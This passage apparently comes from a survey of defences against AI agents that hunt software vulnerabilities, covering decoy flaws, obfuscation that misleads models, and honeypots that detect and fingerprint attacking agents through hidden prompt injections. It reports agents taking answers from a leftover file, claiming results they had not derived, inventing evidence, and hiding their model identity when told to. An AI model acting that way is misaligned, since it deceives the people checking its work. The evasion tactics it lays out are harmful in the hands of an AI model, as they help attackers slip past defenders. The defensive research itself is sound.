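RedHerring has three other kinds of condition. In one, the equation does have four solutions, but the code also requires a property that none of them has. An agent that tries to solve the equation would discover the contradiction only at the end.

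In practice, the attacker may be able to avoid the hard problem. The Wireshark decoy builds the 2,048-bit *x* by repeating a 32-bit size value, *v*, 64 times. So *x* equals *v* × *K*, where *K* is a fixed number that anyone can calculate, and the condition becomes *v*²*K*² ≡ *A* (mod *N*). The attacker can divide both sides by *K*² modulo *N* without knowing the primes. Because *v*² has at most 64 bits and is far smaller than *N*, only one number could equal *v*². If that number is not the square of a 32-bit number, the condition can never be true. A short script could check this almost instantly, so a decoy like this one depends on the agent not noticing the shortcut.

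### What the agents found

Zhang and colleagues tested RedHerring on 70 vulnerable versions of 33 projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Five open-weight models (Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3) searched each version twice, once in its original form and once with five decoys added. All five ran in the Claude Code harness, and a search could last up to three hours or 300 rounds. The agents submitted proofs of concept to a server, which ran them and counted the distinct crashes.

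Every model found fewer real flaws when decoys were present, with drops ranging from 38.7% for GLM-5.3 to 60.4% for Qwen3.8-Flash. Decoys took up 30.6% to 51.5% of the text the models generated and an estimated 32.5% to 49.9% of their running time. Models that spent more effort on decoys also had larger drops, which supports the explanation that decoys work by diverting effort.

However, findings fell by more than the share of effort diverted to decoys. Qwen3.8-Flash spent about half its effort on decoys but reported three-fifths fewer findings. The measured shares of effort may even be too high, because a round counted as decoy work if any part of its reasoning concerned a decoy. Decoys may widen the gap by making an agent more suspicious of real flaws too. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, since Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The direction of the effect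 is fairly convincing because it was the same in five models, but the exact percentages are less certain.

Decoys can hold an agent's attention even after it has recognised them, as happened in a search of OpenSC, a smart card library. By round 10, the agent had noticed an inserted file of 8,208 lines and concluded that somebody had planted it. In round 15 it decided to ignore the inserted code, but planned another look in the same message. It was still returning to the decoys after round 200, and it ended the search with one real crash. The test may have encouraged the agent to keep looking, because it attributed the files to the creator of a benchmark and later wondered whether they were the intended targets. An attacker's agent searching ordinary software would have less reason to suspect that.

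Zhang and colleagues also ran tests with Qwen3.8-Flash in which they removed parts of the decoys to see which ones mattered. The effect weakened when they removed the copied flaw but kept the hard condition, or kept the flaw but replaced the hard condition with a simple one that is always false. Harmless code behind a simple condition had the smallest effect, even though the agent generated more text about it than about either other variant. Extra reading alone therefore does not explain the result. They did not try conditions of intermediate difficulty, so it is unclear whether a decoy needs cryptography or whether a moderately confusing calculation is enough.

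The effect also grew with the number of decoys, increasing more from three to five than from one to three. The largest number tested was five.

In another test, researchers told Qwen3.8-Flash that the code might contain decoys that no input can trigger. The warning reduced the share of its output spent on decoys from about half to about 30%, but the model still found 37.2% fewer flaws than it did with the same warning and no decoys. The warning also led it to find fewer flaws in the original code, so even a rumour that a project uses decoys might help protect it.

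Preparing the material for all 70 versions took 30 hours, and inserting five decoys took an average of 69 minutes per version. The source code grew by 13.8%, while the programs slowed by less than 1% and passed all their existing tests.

### Attackers outside the tests

Claude and GPT models refused the task, so the strongest models at the end of 2026 are untested, though an attacker might get past the refusals. Stronger models might dismiss decoys faster, but the results don't show a simple trend. GLM-5.3, which had the second-highest count on the original code, lost the least, while the other models' losses followed their ability less closely.

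The results also depend on the three-hour limit. An agent with several days could finish examining five decoys and move on, unless it kept returning to them as it did in OpenSC. Zhang and colleagues also forbade fuzzers, which the decoys would barely affect because a fuzzer finds bugs by running code rather than reading it, and the flawed code behind the condition never runs. An attacker who used both an agent and a fuzzer would probably be hindered less.

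The warned agent had been told that decoys might exist, but not what they looked like. An attacker who has read the paper could describe them, or tell the agent to skip any code that depends on arithmetic with enormous constants. Skipping such code makes sense even if the condition might have a solution, because finding a square root modulo *N* is as hard as finding its two prime factors. If *x* can take any value, the attacker could not reach the flaw. Zhang and colleagues reply that an agent that skips such code will also miss real flaws behind similar input checks. That is plausible for a cryptographic library, but a program that reads images is unlikely to need to square numbers modulo a 617-digit constant.

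A more basic problem for most open-source projects is that their public history would show when the decoys were added and exactly which lines they added. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only the released version, and they gave their agents no record of earlier changes. Removing the history would not be enough if the attacker had an older release, since comparing it with the new one would reveal the same lines. The attacker could also search the older release, which has no decoys, and then check whether any flaws found there still work in the new one.

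Decoys are therefore better suited to software whose source code is normally private but might leak. A project could also include them from its first release, but later updates might still expose them. Other ways of misleading a model, such as false comments and renamed functions, change existing code instead of adding a fake flaw.

### Living with the extra code

The decoys stay in the program while its developers keep changing it. The defender's proof covers the exact text of the condition's code, so even reformatting the file means repeating the check. If somebody removed or reversed the condition by mistake, the program could expose users to a working copy of a real flaw. Three of the four kinds of condition also rely on the cryptographic library OpenSSL, which some projects would have to add.

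The new code also runs on real input, because the program has to evaluate the condition. Zhang and colleagues compared the two versions and found no change in behaviour, but they have not proved that the versions behave the same on every input. Reviewers might object to hidden code that guards a dangerous operation with a secret, since a backdoor can look much the same.

The decoys would also mislead the project's own tools. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that AI scanners led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months. To keep this benefit, developers would have to run such scanners on a clean copy or instruct them to ignore the decoys, and anyone who obtained those instructions could use them to make their own scanners ignore the decoys too.

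### The cost to honest researchers and maintainers

Like fake crashes, decoys would also waste the time of researchers who want to help fix a program. If these researchers found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer flaws, more would be left for attackers. In October 2026, Stenberg announced a version of curl that fixed 22 vulnerabilities. If outside researchers using AI had found all of them, and decoys had cut their findings by 38.7%, eight or nine would have remained.

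Some researchers would also report the decoys. Zhang and colleagues treat an unproven report as a disadvantage to the attacker because it makes the agent's output less reliable. But if an honest researcher is running the agent, the maintainers have to deal with that report.

Curl's experience shows how much time mistaken reports can take. In *Death by a thousand slops* (daniel.haxx.se, July 2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the year's reports were worthless AI output and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours, so one mistaken report about a decoy could take up 1.5 to 12 person-hours. Curl stopped paying for reports in early 2026, and ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* mentions seven submissions within 16 hours shortly before that decision.

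The reports then became much better, but the workload grew. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring and that all of the hundreds received in recent months involved AI. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports during July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. By late October, about ten reports were arriving each day, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026. In his slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he says that assessing an issue takes hours to days and that better reports take longer.

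Even accurate reports often overstate the danger. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found no bug in three. The last report reversed the problem, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. A decoy modelled on a real flaw could produce more reports that are detailed, plausible and wrong. According to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, maintainers of several projects told Stenberg of a similar flood of reports, including those of Wireshark, the target in Zhang and colleagues' example.

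A project could limit the damage by requiring a working proof of concept, which nobody can produce for a RedHerring decoy. This requirement burdens researchers less than it used to, because AI tools now often supply a proof of concept for real flaws. It would not filter out reports of Chaff Bugs, which do crash the program, but the developers could check those reports against their private list of inserted bugs.

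Rejecting a report about a decoy can also expose it. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked researchers to file low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as public issues. If curl used decoys, attackers could read those issues and learn which code to ignore. A company with private source code could handle such reports confidentially and, as with anti-fuzzing, give trusted researchers a clean copy.

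## Code changes that mislead language models

Developers can rewrite a program in many ways without changing what it does, such as by editing comments or renaming a variable from "password" to "x7". Language models rely on comments, names and the general shape of the code when they judge what a program does, so a defender can use such rewrites to make real flaws harder for a model to recognise. RedHerring's decoys, by contrast, leave those flaws as visible as before but take up time the agent could spend on the real flaws.

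### Scrambled code

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, sorted 19 obfuscation techniques into three groups:

- Layout changes affect the surface of the code. They replace meaningful names, delete comments or rewrite part of the program in another language.
- Data-flow changes disguise fixed values, or split and merge variables.
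- Control-flow changes hide the order of the steps. The most drastic is virtualization, which translates the code into an invented set of instructions and adds an interpreter to run them.

They applied these techniques to 565 short files, each with a known flaw, written in C, C++, Python or Solidity, a language for programs that run on a blockchain. Fifteen models from the DeepSeek, OpenAI, Qwen and Llama families then searched the original and rewritten files for flaws. A model succeeded if it named the right type of flaw.

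Most techniques had little overall effect because models gained nearly as many detections as they lost. After a change, models missed a flaw they had previously found in 7.5% to 10.7% of comparisons, depending on the programming language, and found one they had previously missed in 6.4% to 8.1%. Virtualization was the clearest exception. DeepSeek-R1 identified 29% of the flaws in the original C files but only 5% after virtualization. Mixing programming languages was the next most effective technique. Deleting the comments, however, raised DeepSeek-R1's detection rate to 35%. Li and colleagues suggest that some changes remove misleading clues, so the model relies more on the code itself.

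Obfuscation rarely lowered models' scores when they only had to classify a file as vulnerable or not. One Qwen model's score on the C files rose from 39% to 80% after renaming. Every file contained a flaw, so a model that flagged odd-looking code more often would have scored higher. Such vague warnings are useful to an attacker only if testing them takes little effort.

### Familiar code with a small deviation

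Familiar Pattern Attacks use code that looks ordinary, so they are harder to spot than scrambled code. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model that recognises a common piece of code tends to rely on what such code usually does, without checking the details. In one example, a function tests whether a letter is a vowel, but its list of vowels omits the lower-case "u". Given a "u", the function returns false, while models expect it to return true. If the program uses that result to choose between two branches, the model predicts the wrong branch.

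Bernstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the output of 50 short Python functions. The models' accuracy ranged from 84% to 92%. It stayed between 77% and 94% when the researchers added a correct version of a familiar algorithm, but fell to between 9% and 24% when the algorithm contained a small deviation. Replacing names in the code with random text made little difference, so the models were mostly reacting to the code's structure. The altered algorithms still misled the models after translation into C, Rust and Go, and a prompt that explained the trick left average accuracy unchanged at 16.7%. Each altered algorithm that worked cost a few cents to generate.

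Models that reason at length before answering did better. OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not misled by most of the patterns, although one cut their average accuracy from 100% to 13%. Predicting a function's output is also only part of finding a flaw. Bernstein and colleagues assume that the attacker never runs the code, but an agent could run the vowel function once and see its output.

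### Making a model refuse

*Acoda* (Rao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python tool that combines eight code changes intended to stop the analysis altogether. Several make harmless code look dangerous so that a model's safety training leads it to refuse. Others disguise text, add false summaries or insert the special markers used to end a model's output.

A genetic algorithm chooses which code changes to combine. It applies each change to the program and prompts three small models to restore the code to a readable form. A version scores highest when a model refuses, and mistakes in the restored code also raise its score. The algorithm then combines the changes from the best versions, and after two rounds each version contains three changes.

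Rao and colleagues tested the resulting code changes on 100 short programs and seven models not used in the search. The most affected model refused or failed to restore the code in about 70% of cases, and larger models generally did so less often. GPT-4o refused in more than 40% of cases. The changed programs ran as fast as the originals but were about twice as long.

The algorithm chose false summaries least often, which suggests that models could usually work out the purpose of such short programs from the code. The refusals are a fragile defence because an attacker can delete comments and unused code before the model reads the program, or choose a model that rarely refuses. CodeGemma, one of the three models used in the search, never refused, and Acoda's combinations defeated it less often than random ones did (50% of cases versus 62%).

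### Agents that can run the program

Most of these tests used models that could only read code. In *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested their tool, AntiAgent, against agents that could also run code. AntiAgent protects JavaScript, which websites send to every visitor as source code.

AntiAgent searches for code changes that mislead detection agents, much as a fuzzer searches for useful inputs. A model rewrites a small program with a known flaw, and a detection agent examines the new version. The tool favours versions on which the agent misses the flaw, names the wrong type or incorrectly traces how input reaches it. After 300 rounds on each of 40 programs, Tian and colleagues turned the successful changes into 111 rules and inspected every rule by hand. When the tool protects a new program, a model chooses where to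 apply the rules but cannot write code, which limits the damage it can do.

One kind of rule makes a program appear to clean an input while it still uses the original. Tian and colleagues tested this on ua-parser-js, a library that an attacker can slow down with a long input. The agent Codex found this flaw in the unaltered library by trying such an input. In the altered version, it concluded that the library had cleaned the input, ran a small test that seemed to confirm this, and reported nothing. Running the program helped only if the agent chose the right test.

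The main evaluation used 40 real applications, averaging about 37,000 lines, whose flaws were disclosed after the tested models were released. Four agents found 52.0% to 60.7% fewer flaws when AntiAgent protected the code. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 found every flaw in the originals but only 45% in the protected versions. The protected versions ran 11% slower on average, were 37% larger and passed all the projects' tests. A standard obfuscator more than doubled running time and size and was less effective against every agent. Tian and colleagues' adaptation of the Familiar Pattern Attack was also less effective, and the programs it produced passed only 68.5% of the tests.

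### Rewrites that look like ordinary maintenance

Even routine edits can mislead an agent. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, noticed that agents often found a flaw in one version of a project but missed it in the next. After a developer moved two operations into a separate function in the networking library Mongoose, the agent followed a false lead until its budget ran out. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in agents that repair faults.

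Zhu and colleagues collected common edits from about 2,000 changes to real C and C++ projects. They used 21 of these edits, such as moving repeated code into a shared function or replacing a series of conditions with a lookup table. A model applied each edit, and the researchers checked that the program still passed its tests and contained the flaw. To succeed, an agent had to produce a working proof of concept, and it was not given a description of the flaw.

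| Version of the code | Success of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
| One ordinary edit, average of 21 | 36.8% |
| One artificial change, average of six | 49.7% |
| Misleading names alone | 23.3% |
| Three ordinary edits combined | 20.0% |

The choice of tasks may exaggerate the effect. Zhu and colleagues kept only flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had already found in the original code, so a rewrite was more likely to lower its success rate than raise it. Undoing some of the edits in the original code also lowered success, which fits this explanation. But reformatting did not lower it, so the code's structure seems to matter. One of the edits made flaws easier to find for two weaker models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

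In 80% of the failures that Zhu and colleagues examined, the agent submitted a proof of concept that did not work, then stopped. Quadrupling the budget helped only a little, with success on altered code levelling off at about 42%. Repeating the search may help more, because an attacker needs only one success. If each run had an independent 36.8% chance of finding a flaw, three runs would find one about 75% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the agent faces the same misleading structure on each run.

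An attacker can also have an agent tidy the code first. When Zhu and colleagues told the agent which change they had made, tidying recovered 25.9 percentage points of success on artificially altered code but only 3.5 on code with ordinary edits. False names, the most effective single change, were easy to replace with sensible ones. However, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) reports that misleading names persisted when Claude Opus 4.6 cleaned up two kinds of program.

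### What obfuscation costs each side

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to recover a password from a small compiled program that it could examine but not run. The researchers protected the program in different ways with Tigress, an academic obfuscator, and obtained results for 20 versions.

Claude solved the unprotected version in two minutes for $0.43. It solved eight of the 20 versions, spending an average of $2.39 on each success and $4.83 on each failure. Including failures, it spent about $9.60 per solved version. It solved none of the versions with the heaviest combinations of techniques. When the researchers applied more aggressive settings to six of the solved versions, Claude still solved all six, though one cost 4.5 times as much as before.

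The researchers also had Claude help write three new obfuscators, and refined each one based on Claude's successful and failed attempts to solve it. Claude solved the first version of one obfuscator at a cost of $2.56, but failed on the second in an attempt that cost $8.83. Another protected program ran in 55 milliseconds, yet Claude failed to solve it in an attempt that cost nearly $10. Elastic Security Labs concludes that a motivated person could build such a defence in a long weekend.

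An extra $10 per program could discourage an attacker scanning thousands of them, but it would hardly matter to one willing to spend $20,000 on a single valuable target, as Carlini and colleagues did when searching OpenBSD. Elastic Security Labs also expects the defender's advantage to shrink once agents can run the programs they examine.

Quarkslab's *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* supports that expectation. The company, which develops software protections, gave Claude agents a shell, emulators and obfuscated programs containing hidden text. The agents usually found the routine that decoded the text, copied it out and ran it. They never untangled the obfuscation. Some reported answers they had not properly derived, and one took the answers from a file the researchers had left in its workspace by mistake. Finding a vulnerability is a different task, but an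 agent could similarly isolate a suspicious function and test it without understanding the rest of the program.

Names and comments don't affect a fuzzer, and an input that triggers a flaw in the original program should also trigger it in a rewrite that preserves the program's behavior. A defender facing agents that use fuzzers would therefore also need anti-fuzzing.

### Choosing what to protect

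Some methods require the defender to know where the flaw is, but a developer who knew about the flaw would normally just fix it. Tian and colleagues criticize CoTDeceptor, an earlier tool that keeps rewriting a program until a model misses a particular flaw, for this requirement. A defender can apply AntiAgent or the edits studied by Zhu and colleagues across the program without knowing where the flaw is, but some of the changes may then expose a flaw instead of hiding it.

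As with decoys, an attacker who has an unaltered copy of the code could avoid the defence, and Tian and colleagues assume that the attacker has no such copy. Ordinary edits could stay in a public project permanently, since developers can work with the edited code. But an attacker could search several older releases for the same flaw, and the variation between versions that Zhu and colleagues observed would give the attacker more chances to find it.

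### Misleading the defender's own tools

As with anti-fuzzing and decoys, a company can keep an unaltered copy of its code for its own AI reviewers, but the changes would hinder outside researchers. Changes made in the code that developers work on every day would mislead the company's AI reviewers too.

The same techniques can hide malicious code. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that false comments could make four AI detectors miss planted flaws more than 90% of the time. Telling the detectors to distrust comments helped little. Removing claims the detectors could not verify, or having them first judge the code without comments, worked much better. Attackers can use the same remedies against a defender's false comments.

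Widespread use of misleading code would also make malware harder to recognise, because deception would no longer be a strong sign of bad intent. Legitimate programs could come under suspicion. In Quarkslab's tests, Claude repeatedly described the company's own protective code as spyware or a backdoor, and sometimes invented evidence to support the claim.

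## Recognising an automated attacker from its behaviour

The defences described so far protect the code. The operator of a live service can also watch the attacker's requests, but must first distinguish them from other users' requests.

### Counting failed contacts

Port scanners are an old kind of automated attacker. They try to connect to one machine after another, looking for any that run a vulnerable service. Early detectors counted the machines each visitor contacted and flagged visitors that exceeded a threshold, such as 15 machines within a set time. An attacker who knew the time limit could avoid detection by scanning more slowly, and search engines' crawlers could cause false alarms.

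Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, looked at failures instead. (The lead author is Jaeyeon Jung, not the Jung whose team built Fuzzification.) Legitimate visitors usually know which machine they want. A scanner guesses, so many of its contacts go to machines that don't exist or don't offer the service. The method, called threshold random walk, updates a score whenever a visitor contacts a machine for the first time:

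Λ = [Pr(Y₁ | scanner) / Pr(Y₁ | legitimate)] × [Pr(Y₂ | scanner) / Pr(Y₂ | legitimate)] × …

Each Y is the outcome of one contact, either success or failure. Λ is a likelihood ratio that compares the probability of the whole series of outcomes for a scanner with its probability for a legitimate visitor. Suppose 80% of a legitimate visitor's contacts succeed and 20% of a scanner's do.

- A failure has a probability of 0.8 for a scanner and 0.2 for a legitimate visitor, so it multiplies the odds that the visitor is a scanner by 4.
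- A success has the opposite probabilities, so it divides the odds by 4.

The operator then decides how many errors to accept. To catch 99% of scanners and flag at most 1% of legitimate visitors, the operator sets the upper threshold to 0.99/0.01 = 99 and the lower one to 0.01/0.99 = 1/99. The score starts at 1. Three failures bring it to 64, and a fourth brings it to 256, so the detector flags the visitor. Four successes bring it to 1/256, so the detector clears the visitor. A scanner that makes one lucky guess has to fail five times before the score passes 99.

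The test needs more contacts as the two groups become more alike. The paper's formula gives an average of 5.4 contacts to flag a scanner whose guesses succeed 20% of the time, and 11.8 for one whose guesses succeed 40% of the time.

Jung, Paxson and colleagues tested the method on a day of traffic at each of two research laboratories. At the larger one, it caught all 122 scanners that the existing system had caught, after an average of four contacts, whereas the existing system waited for 20. Of the 13,900 visitors the method flagged, only 33 appeared to be legitimate, and 29 of those were either crawlers or proxies passing on requests from many users. The researchers admit that the evaluation is partly circular, because they used failure rates to decide which unidentified visitors were probably scanners.

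An attacker who knows some working addresses can alternate them with guesses, so that the score moves between 4 and 1 and never reaches a threshold. Spreading the scan over many IP addresses also avoids detection, because the method judges each address separately. In a campaign described in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), an AI system changed its IP addresses and fixed its own errors without human help. Legitimate contacts may also fail more often than they used to, because machines and services now come and go on many networks, as Alsaleh and van Oorschot point out in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2011).

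### Scripts, people and AI agents

Failure counts can expose a careless search, but they don't show whether a script, a person or an AI agent is behind it. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) was the first attempt to distinguish the three in the field. Reworr and Volkov modified Cowrie, a honeypot that imitates a server accepting remote command-line logins over SSH. They placed it at ten IP addresses in several countries, under names suggesting sensitive targets, such as a government defence site.

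The honeypot tested visitors in two ways. First, it hid instructions in its welcome message, its files and the output of common commands. One asked the reader to run a made-up command, "cat8193", and another said that the command's key was the name of the first US president. A fixed script would not respond to these instructions, though a person might. Second, the honeypot measured reply time. In trials, agents running GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most scripts were as fast as the agents, so speed alone is weak evidence of an agent. A visitor who follows the hidden instructions quickly is probably an agent.

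In about three months, the honeypot logged 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents. One followed the instructions with a median reply time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was more likely a person following the instructions. By December 2025, Palisade Research's dashboard for the project, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 attempts and 14 possible agents, three of which had passed both tests. The agent counts leave out any that ignored the hidden instructions.

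### Why rare attackers are hard to detect

If a detector caught every agent and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other attempts, it would raise about 8,130 false alarms on Palisade's traffic and eight correct ones. About one alarm in 1,000 would be right. For half the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

Combining tests can reduce false alarms. If two tests each make one mistake in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same attempt only once in a million. The improvement is smaller if both tests tend to be wrong about the same visitors. The calculation also treats every attempt as a separate visitor, but one script can make thousands of attempts. An operator who grouped attempts by source would have fewer alarms to examine.

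Threshold random walk avoided this problem because hostile visitors were common. Among visitors who contacted at least four machines at the larger laboratory, known or suspected attackers outnumbered legitimate visitors by five to one. If only one visitor in 1,000 had been a scanner, the starting odds would have been 1 to 999. Four failures would have raised them to 256 to 999, which is only a 20% chance that the visitor was a scanner.

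Field reports from 2026 show that agents attack real services, but not how common such attacks are. Help Net Security's *Non-interactive SSH attacks dominate after login* (2026) describes 11 SSH honeypots that researchers at the Czech Technical University ran for 15 days. In 99.23% of 177,622 logged-in sessions, the visitor ran a single command and left, usually in under a second. The researchers searched every session for prompt injections and the names of AI models and found neither. These findings are only weak evidence that agents were absent, because an agent has little reason to name its model in a command, and its harness may open a new session for each command.

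Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a much larger honeypot network, MadPot, which records nearly two billion interactions a day. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* describes one visitor that connected to a decoy server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI agents find and call tools. The visitor read the descriptions of the server's tools and, within 348 milliseconds, correctly used one of the tools to take planted credentials. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error.

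AWS reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools and would probably have mistyped something, while a fixed script could not have used tools it had never seen. The timing also fits an agent. About a quarter of the actions came within half a second of the previous one, but the visitor paused for 30 to 68 seconds when changing its approach. AWS still had only moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026).

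Sometimes the defender can read an attacking agent's instructions directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service and received over 127,000 requests. One attacker tried to run an agent on it, which sent Symantec the agent's full instructions. Most agents use a model hosted elsewhere, so the defender has to recognise them from their requests alone.

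### Services that ask for a name

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify an attacker's model and harness from such requests. Their honeypots hold something useful to an agent, such as passwords, and release it only after the agent supplies informative input. The researchers call these honeypots shibboleth traps, after a biblical story in which people's pronunciation of "shibboleth" revealed where they came from.

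Some inputs are more useful than others for telling agents apart. Nearly every agent requests a home page in the same way, but two models will rarely write the same paragraph. Pasquini and colleagues measure how much two agents' answers differ with the total variation distance, which is 0 if the agents give the same answers equally often and 1 if their answers never overlap. If a form offers two options and one model picks the first 70% of the time while another picks it 20% of the time, the distance is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If both models are equally likely to visit, the best guess from one answer about which model gave it is right 75% of the time. A good trap collects inputs for which the average distance between pairs of agents is close to 1.

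One trap is an MCP server that appears to hold keys and passwords for electricity substations. To connect, an agent must state which model it runs on. The field for this looks like an ordinary part of the protocol. The server rejects badly formatted names and common placeholders. It never gives an example of a valid name, because agents would copy it.

Agents often give false names without being told to. Of the 15 models tested, 13 gave the name of the retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six retired models before its own. The researchers therefore take the first correctly formatted name that is not on a list of common false ones. Across three traps, this rule identified the model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given.

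An alternative is to ask the agent for its name in a prompt injection. In a direct comparison, the MCP trap got the true name in 14 of 15 runs and the injection in none of 30. Every agent that received the injection recognised it as one. Of the 21 agents in runs where no machine's name gave the experiment away, 12 went on to call the server a honeypot or a trap. No agent treated the MCP trap's request for a name as hostile during the attack. The injection had already been published, so a new one might do better, but the result suggests that a honeypot relying on Palisade's original method would now miss many agents.

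### Writing style as evidence

Once connected to the MCP trap, the agent has to write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo a change. Models differ in wording and organisation, and the researchers use these differences to identify them:

1. They split each text into character n-grams, which here are overlapping sequences of two to five characters within a word. "Deploy" contains "de", "dep", "ploy" and so on.
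2. They give each sequence a weight that rises with its frequency in the text and falls with the number of other texts that contain it. Sequences found almost everywhere, such as "th", therefore count for little.
3. They average the weights over everything the agent wrote, which produces a long list of numbers, and subtract the average for all known models.
4. They compare this fingerprint with a template for each model, made in the same way from a few recorded attacks, and choose the most similar.

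The comparison uses cosine similarity:

cos(f, T) = (f · T) / (‖f‖ ‖T‖)

Here f is the fingerprint and T is a template. The top line multiplies corresponding numbers and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors. The result is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other. Suppose there were only two sequences and the fingerprint was (3, 1). A template of (2, 1) would score (6 + 1)/(√10 × √5) = 0.99, while (1, −2) would score (3 − 2)/(√10 × √5) = 0.14, so the model with the first template is the better match.

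To add a new model, the defender needs only a few recordings of its attacks. However, the method always picks the nearest template, so it will misidentify any model that has no template.

Pasquini and colleagues ran most of the models in three popular harnesses, with six attacks for each pairing of model and harness. Each agent had one of seven tasks, such as collecting credentials or getting in unnoticed. The traps included the MCP server, an SSH server and a desk for approving technical changes. The desk communicates through A2A, a protocol for messages between agents.

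| Trap | Declared name alone | Writing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| A2A change desk | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | Not collected | Not applicable |

A random guess among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so writing is useful evidence, but the declared names account for most of the accuracy. The combined method was still 90% to 92% accurate on a harness or task left out of the templates. Accuracy from writing alone fell to 36% for unfamiliar tasks on the MCP server. Most of the strongest commercial models were missing from the tests because they refused to carry out the attacks. Claude Opus 5 was included through a programme that gives approved users access for security work.

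### Probing the harness

The harness has less influence on what an agent writes, so the researchers built a separate trap around the way harnesses handle commands and their results. It imitates a system for updating a group of machines and has three kinds of probe:

- **Hidden passwords.** A log on the server leaks three credentials: a password inside a web address, a two-part token and a three-part token. Some harnesses blank out the middle of anything that looks secret before the model reads it. Hermes Agent does this to both tokens, OpenClaw to the password and the three-part token, and OpenCode and Claude Code to none of them. If the agent tries to log in with a shortened two-part token, it is probably running in Hermes Agent.
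- **Time limits.** The server waits 150 seconds before answering one request. Some harnesses cancel the command after a fixed time. Others leave it running and let the model continue, so the server receives new requests in the meantime.
- **Order of requests.** The instructions on the server tell the agent to check several machines. If the model asks for all the checks at once, some harnesses run them together and others run them one at a time.

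Each result rules out some harnesses. The researchers based the expected behaviour on the source code of about 20 harnesses and wrote their rules before running the attacks. The trap identified the right one of four harnesses in 92% of runs, with rates from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code.

About half of these correct answers rested on clues that the model could also have produced, for instance by setting its own time limit. Clues that only a harness could produce never led to a wrong answer, but they decided just 44% of runs. Several of the errors came from visits of only four to six requests. The result for Claude Code is also hard to interpret because Claude Opus 5 was the only model run in it. An attacker could change the time limits or turn off password blanking, and the study did not test an altered harness.

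### When the agent hides its identity

Pasquini and colleagues also told six models never to reveal their names and to give a particular false one. The agents obeyed in 92% of runs on the A2A trap. The accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%, and the combined method fell to the same level because it accepts any plausible name. The accuracy of identifying models from their writing fell only from 81% to 77%. Both figures are higher than the 54% in the table, but they cover fewer models and a single task, so they don't show that this method is usually so accurate.

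The researchers suggest accepting a declared name only if the defender has a template for that model, and otherwise relying on the writing. This rule raised accuracy for the disguised agents from 8% to 79%, but it worked because all three false names belonged to models without templates. An attacker who claimed to be using one of the 15 models with templates would still pass the check. The defender could ignore declared names altogether, but would lose their benefit against the many attackers who don't hide.

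Attackers could also disguise the writing, for example by having a second model produce it. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work, GhostPrint, in which a company selling access to a weak model could train it to imitate another model's fingerprint. Such tricks take some effort, and the attacker has to know that the service is a trap. The researchers have published their code, which makes the traps easier to recognise. They expect any deception to become less effective as attackers learn about it, so they had Claude Opus 5 design and revise the traps automatically. After each simulated attack, they asked the attacking agent whether it had suspected a honeypot and used the answer to improve the next version.

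### Identification from commands and page actions

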